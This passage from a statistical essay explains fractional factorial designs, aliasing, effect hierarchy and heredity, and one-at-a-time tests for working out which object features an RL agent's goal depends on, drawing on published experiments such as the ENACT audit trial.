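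The method works better at resolution IV. In the eight-level test with I = ABCD, the interactions AB and CD have identical signs, but the columns for A|B+ and C|D+ have a correlation of only 0.5. *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* attributes the method's ability to separate effects to this partial overlap. The method works best when one pair of features has main effects and the other doesn't, which is also when heredity gives an answer.

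### Removing one feature at a time

A required feature has its full effect when every other feature is right, so a tester could measure only that effect, using levels that each have one wrong feature. For k features, k such levels are enough to identify any conjunction among them. Including the training cell as a baseline brings the total to k + 1.

For the agent in this section, five such levels would have been enough from the start. The quarter-fraction and its shortest follow-up use eleven.

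Textbooks usually object that changing one factor at a time is inefficient because each run contributes to only one comparison, while a factorial experiment uses every run to estimate every effect. To test this objection for four features, suppose both tests use T episodes in total, divided equally among their levels, and each episode has variance σ².

The one-at-a-time test runs T/5 episodes in each of five levels. The difference between the training cell and another level has a standard error of √(10σ²/T), or about 3.16σ/√T. If the feature is part of the goal, this difference is 1, regardless of how many other features the agent needs. In the full crossing, a feature's main effect has a standard error of 2σ/√T, but the effect is only 2^(1−m) when the feature is part of an m-feature conjunction. The next table gives the effect divided by its standard error, in units of √T/σ.

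| Features in the goal | One feature removed | Full crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.063 |

The textbook objection holds for a single-feature goal but not for a conjunction. A full crossing averages the effect of colour over every combination of the other features, and in most of those combinations an agent with a conjunctive goal would avoid the object regardless of its colour.

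For example, suppose an agent reaches the right object in 90% of episodes and any other object in 10%. Then σ is 0.3 and the effects shrink to 80% of their full size. With a hundred episodes, a required feature's effect is 8.4 standard errors in the one-at-a-time test. In the full crossing, it is 13.3 standard errors if the goal has one feature, 6.7 if it has two and 3.3 if it has three.

The advantage depends on how many features are tested as well as how many are in the goal. For a two-feature goal, the one-at-a-time test is stronger with up to six features, and the two tests tie at seven. For a three-feature goal, the one-at-a-time test is stronger with up to thirty.

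A tester can improve the one-at-a-time test by running more episodes in the training cell, because every comparison uses that cell. With four features, the best division gives the training cell twice as many episodes as each of the other four levels, which raises the ratio from 0.32 to 0.33. If earlier episodes under the same conditions have already measured the training cell precisely, all T episodes can go to the other four levels, and the ratio is 0.50, the same as for the full crossing with a single-feature goal.

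Comparing main effects is somewhat unfair to the full crossing, because a tester who assumes a conjunction could compare the goals' predictions directly. The goals "colour" and "colour and shape" disagree in four of the sixteen levels, or T/4 episodes, compared with T/5 in the one-at-a-time test. But "colour and shape" and "colour, shape and position" disagree in only two levels, or T/8 episodes. The full crossing is still better for smaller goals and worse for larger ones.

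### Either-or goals and changing backgrounds

The other textbook objection is that one-at-a-time tests miss interactions. This is a serious problem if the agent might have an either-or goal, because it would then succeed in every level where only one feature is wrong. It would appear indifferent to all the features, or appear to pursue something the tester forgot to list.

The tester can add the mirror image of the test, in which each level's object has one feature right and all the others wrong. An agent with an either-or goal goes to the object exactly when the right feature is one it accepts. With five features, the two sets make ten levels, six fewer than the half-fraction, and together they identify all 57 goals that are conjunctive or either-or.

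Some mixed goals still can't be told apart. Suppose the agent wants green objects that are either discs or in the corner. It stays away when only the colour is wrong, and it goes to the object when only the shape or only the position is wrong. In the mirror-image levels it never goes to anything, so the tester learns that the agent needs the right colour and something else, but not what else it needs. An agent that wants green objects that are either discs or alone gives the same responses. Separating the two requires a level with green objects of the wrong shape, where either the position or the count is right but not both. For example, three green squares in the corner would attract the first agent but not the second.

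In data-processing workflows, turning on one option can raise or lower the score depending on the other settings. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of four or six on–off options in such workflows. In a text-retrieval task, counting each word only once raised the score by 0.160 when another option was off and lowered it by 0.084 when that option was on. Of the 36 task conditions, 24 had a reversal like this in which both effects were larger than 5% of the range of scores. Testing the options from a single starting point could therefore have given the wrong sign for an effect under other settings.

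These are software options, not features of a goal. In a goal test, a reversal would mean that restoring a training feature attracts the agent in some levels and repels it in others. Neither a conjunctive nor an either-or goal can produce this, but an agent that had learned to avoid something could, and some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents may have learned to avoid green. The one-at-a-time test would not detect the reversal unless the tester also used a second background.

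A regression can find a best combination of options and still misestimate what individual options do. Ning and colleagues fitted a regression with pairwise interactions to ten of the sixteen combinations in each of 22 four-option tasks. The regression found a best combination in 15 tasks, but in 13 of those its estimate of at least one option's effect, under some setting of the other options, was off by more than 10% of the range of scores.

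## Which aliases are tolerable when the suspected goal is conjunctive

Any fraction has aliases, so a tester has to decide which ones to accept. In *Fractional Factorials*, the statistician R. A. Bailey gives a criterion for any set of effects that a fraction can estimate only together. The experimenter must either be able to assume that at most one of them is non-zero or accept being unable to estimate any of them.

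Even an estimate of zero depends on this assumption, because two aliased effects can cancel. The effects in the defining relation must also be zero or of no interest. With I = ABC, for example, the interaction of colour, shape and position cannot be separated from the average response, which is a problem if the tester suspects that the agent wants green discs in the corner.

The criterion does not specify why an effect should be zero. Experimenters usually justify this assumption by effect hierarchy or effect heredity, and a tester can also use the agent's training record.

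### Hierarchy and heredity in published experiments

In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) checked both principles against 113 measured responses from 46 published full factorial experiments, mostly in engineering. They counted an effect as active if it was large compared with the typical effect on the same response.

| Effect | Possible | Active | Share active |
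|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

The median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction, so hierarchy held on average. For heredity, Li and colleagues reported how often a two-factor interaction was active, depending on the main effects of its two factors. Their percentages and totals imply these counts:

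| Factors with an active main effect | Possible interactions | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 161 | 53 | 33% |
| One | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |
| Neither | 208 | 1 | 0.48% |

Strict heredity therefore held for 53 of the 63 active interactions, and weak heredity held for all but one. Five of the nine interactions with only one active main effect came from one experiment on clutch drag. In that experiment, the grooving of the friction material had almost no main effect but took part in five active interactions.

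These counts roughly indicate how far to trust each principle. Suppose exactly one of AB and CD is active, and A and B both have main effects. If the interactions are otherwise independent, the odds favour AB by about 100 to 1 when neither C nor D has a main effect, and by about 10 to 1 when one of them does. If all four features have main effects, the odds are even.

Hierarchy is much less useful for the aliased sum C + AB. If A and B both have main effects, AB has a 33% chance of being active, compared with 41% for the main effect of C. The odds in favour of C are only about 1.4 to 1, even in ordinary engineering experiments. The overall rates of 41% for main effects and 11% for interactions overstate the case for C here, because most inactive interactions involve at least one factor without a main effect.

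*Fractional Factorials* applies heredity to an experiment on a chromatograph, an instrument that separates chemical mixtures. With six factors in sixteen runs, one estimate combined the interaction of temperature and injection volume with that of gradient time and initial concentration. Only gradient time and initial concentration had large main effects, so the chapter attributes the estimate to their interaction. The average response was 313 with a long gradient and zero concentration, and 240, 194 and 190 in the other three combinations. The attribution is reasonable, but the analysis had only two degrees of freedom for error, and the interaction wasn't significant even at the 10% level.

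The survey's 41% is probably too high for an agent test that starts from a list of untested features, because experimenters often run a full factorial only after dropping factors that seemed unimportant. The survey's method for identifying active effects would also have missed a perfect conjunction of all the factors in an experiment. Such a conjunction makes all the effects equal, and the method counts an effect as active only if it is at least three times that common size.

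The main objection to hierarchy, however, is logical, and better data wouldn't remove it. A perfect conjunction has interactions as large as its main effects, so a tester who assumes interactions are small rules out the suspected goal before testing for it.

Heredity doesn't have this problem, because every feature in a conjunction has a main effect. JMP's *Principles and Guidelines for Experimental Design* describes a stricter form for larger interactions, in which ABC also requires the interactions AB, AC and BC. A perfect conjunction satisfies that form too.

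Heredity can only rule out interactions, though, and it works only if the estimates of the main effects are themselves reliable.

### Features that varied in training

The training record can rule out main effects as well. Suppose a random half of the training mazes had grey walls and the rest had brick walls, and the agent reached the disc in 98% of the episodes with each. An agent whose goal required grey walls would have ignored the disc in the brick mazes. The walls therefore can't be part of a conjunctive goal, so every effect that involves them is zero for a perfect conjunctive agent.

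The tester can then cross colour, shape and position in eight levels and set the walls by E = ABC. Both values of E were present in training, so it doesn't matter which one is called plus. An agent that pursues green discs in the corner gives an estimate of 0.25 for E + ABC. This estimate must come from ABC, whereas in a similar test with count as the fourth feature, the tester couldn't tell whether it came from ABC or from the main effect of count.

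The test needs eight levels whether the walls are fixed or varied, but varying them also shows whether the result holds with both kinds of wall. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to Fisher, who wrote that varying non-essential conditions gives conclusions a "very much wider inductive basis".

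The tester should look at the agent's success rate for each value of the feature, not just its overall score. When only 2% of CoinRun's training levels had a randomly placed coin, an agent could ignore the coin and lose at most about 2% of the reward.

A feature that varied only within a narrow range during training is harder to dismiss. Suppose the green disc appeared in any of nine squares in the upper right corner. No single square can be necessary, but the agent may still want objects only in that part of the maze. If the tester decides position is irrelevant and uses the four levels with C = AB, an agent that wants green objects in the corner will respond 1, 0, 0, 0. The tester will treat the four levels as a full crossing of colour and shape and wrongly conclude that the agent wants green discs. To rely on the training record, the tester should use only values of the feature that were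 common in training.

The argument also applies only to conjunctive goals. An agent might pursue green objects that are either discs or in a maze with grey walls. Training wouldn't reveal the role of the walls because the object was always a disc. In the eight levels with E = ABC, this agent would go to a green square when it is outside the corner and the walls are grey, but not when it is in the corner and the walls are brick. A tester who had dismissed the walls would think that the agent avoids green squares in the corner, which is strange enough to justify another test.

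### How much resolution a conjunction needs

*Fractional Factorials* gives a general requirement for a tester who has no particular features in mind. A fraction needs resolution 2m + 1 to estimate every effect of up to m features separately, provided that all larger interactions are zero. The product of two such effects has at most 2m letters, so they can't be aliased if every product in the defining relation is longer than that.

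Separating all two-feature interactions from one another requires resolution V, and separating all three-feature interactions requires resolution VII. A conjunctive goal with m features has no interactions among more than m features, so the tester can rule out larger interactions by assuming only a limit on the number of features in the goal.

The smallest fraction of resolution VII is the half-fraction for seven features, with 64 levels. Its responses determine one average, 7 main effects, 21 pairs and 35 triples, which is exactly 64 quantities. With five or six features, only the full crossing can separate all the triples, so six features already need 64 levels and adding a seventh requires no more.

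A tester can recognize a perfect conjunction at a lower resolution, because different goals can give different responses even when their effects are aliased. By the earlier limit of R − 2 features, resolution IV is enough for a goal with two features and resolution V for a goal with three. The tester needs the higher resolutions when the agent may not be perfectly conjunctive, because each effect then has to be estimated separately.

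Testing for a single named conjunction may require even less. Two of its effects are aliased only if their product is in the defining relation, and that product contains only features from the goal. So no product in the defining relation may consist entirely of features in the suspected goal. The fraction then contains every combination of those features' levels.

For example, the quarter-fraction with I = ABD = ACE = BCDE has only eight levels and resolution III, but each product includes count or walls. It can therefore estimate every effect of the goal "green disc in the corner", provided that count and walls have no influence. The test can't establish this, because an agent that also needs a single object and grey walls gives the same responses. The tester needs independent evidence, such as training in which count and walls varied freely.

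A short list of suspected interactions can also keep the test small, depending on how the suspected pairs overlap. *Fractional Factorials* gives an example with five factors in which the only interactions are AB and CD. Although the five main effects and two interactions total only seven, no eight-run quarter-fraction can separate them all. The two three-letter products of a resolution III quarter-fraction share one letter, which must be E to avoid aliasing either interaction with a main effect. The remaining product is then ABCD, which aliases AB with CD, so the experiment needs sixteen runs.

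The chapter's next exercise is to find a design for AB and AC, which share a factor. Eight runs are enough, with D = BC and E = ABC. A tester who can't decide whether an agent wants green discs or green objects in the corner could use this design. It gives correct estimates for all five features whichever goal the agent has. With the earlier generators, D = AB and E = AC, an agent that wants green discs appears to care about count.

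### Verdicts on four kinds of alias

The next table applies these grounds to the aliases in the worked designs. The third column gives the largest false effect a perfect conjunction can produce when only the second effect in the example is present but the tester attributes the whole estimate to the first.

| Alias | Example | False effect | Verdict | Condition for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
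| Main effect with suspected pair | C + AB | 0.5 | Avoid | C varied in training over both test values |
| Pair with pair | AB + CD | 0.5 | Usually tolerable | C or D has no main effect |
| Pair with triple | DE + ABC | 0.25 | Usually tolerable | D or E has no main effect |
| Main effect with triple | D + ABC | 0.25 | Tolerable for small goals | The goal has at most two features, or D varied in training |

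The last two rows get different verdicts even though the false effects are equal. If colour, shape and position have main effects and count and walls don't, the tester can use heredity to attribute DE + ABC to ABC. For D + ABC, the tester can't check whether count has a main effect, because that effect is aliased with ABC.

In both rows with a main effect, reversing the sign of the product turns the false effect negative, which makes it easier to recognize, as in the three-feature test.

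### Screening first or choosing aliases beforehand

Box, Hunter and Hunter's textbook *Statistics for Experimenters* (1978) favours experimenting in stages. The experimenter starts with a small fraction, sees which factors seem to matter, and adds runs to resolve the ambiguities that remain. On this view, a low-resolution design is acceptable because more runs can follow it.

This approach suits conjunctive goals better than you might expect given their large interactions. Every effect of a perfect conjunction is positive, so aliased effects can't cancel in a fraction with only plus signs. Each feature that the agent needs therefore has a positive estimate. Some irrelevant features may also have one, but a follow-up can rule those out.

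Reversed signs distinguish more goals but don't offer this guarantee. An agent that needs all three features produces an estimate of zero for each one in the half with I = −ABC, so a tester might drop them all. Plus signs are therefore safer for a first screen, but reversed signs are better if there will be only one test. The guarantee doesn't extend to either-or goals, because an agent that accepts any of three features produces estimates of zero in the half with I = ABC.

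Collins, Dziak and Li (2009), in *Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables*, treat the choice between a complete and a reduced design as a question of how to manage resources to meet scientific objectives. The experimenter decides beforehand which effects matter most and aliases them with effects that are unlikely to be large. The protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* does this for five components of a health programme, using 16 of the 32 combinations. It accepts aliases between two-way and three-way interactions because its theory doesn't specify any sizeable three-way or four-way interactions.

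A tester who suspects a goal with three features couldn't give that justification, because the suspected goal has a three-way interaction. Planned aliasing depends on the theory behind it, and without a follow-up, nothing will correct a wrong theory. But screening without a follow-up has a similar weakness. Stating the aliases in advance also makes it harder to read an ambiguous result, such as the responses 1, 0, 0, 0, as support for the favourite hypothesis.

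The British trial ENACT combined the two approaches. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features of audit* (Wright-Hughes, Willis and colleagues, 2022) tested six changes to the reports that tell health staff how well they meet clinical standards. The changes included adding a graph, a patient's story and optional details. Each participant saw one version of a report and then rated their intention to meet the standard.

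The researchers used 32 of the 64 combinations, with I = ABCDEF. This made main effects aliases of five-way interactions, two-way interactions aliases of four-way ones, and three-way interactions aliases of each other. They assumed that interactions among four or more changes were negligible. They chose a half-fraction because they had to produce and check a version of each combination for each of five national audits, and the full set would have required 320 versions instead of 160. They rejected a quarter-fraction because it would have made the two-way interactions hard to interpret.

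As Walwyn and colleagues describe, the main analysis included half of the three-way interactions, chosen in advance. The results list these interactions under both names, for example "A * B * E = C * D * F". ENACT was a screening experiment, so the researchers didn't correct for multiple tests and left false positives to be found in later experiments.

The analysis excluded entries from a period when someone had completed the questionnaire repeatedly to collect £25 vouchers, which left 638 of the 1,241 entries. None of the six changes had a main effect on intention, but graphs and optional details interacted (p = 0.047). Intention was higher with either graphs or optional details alone than with both or neither.

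This looks like an exception to heredity, but the evidence is weak. Among fifteen two-way interactions, an average of 0.75 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. The same interaction had a p-value of 0.008 for how easy the report was to understand and 0.006 for the overall user experience, but these ratings came from the same participants, so they aren't independent confirmation. The result could also come from a four-way interaction among the remaining changes, which is the only declared alias of this interaction in the design.
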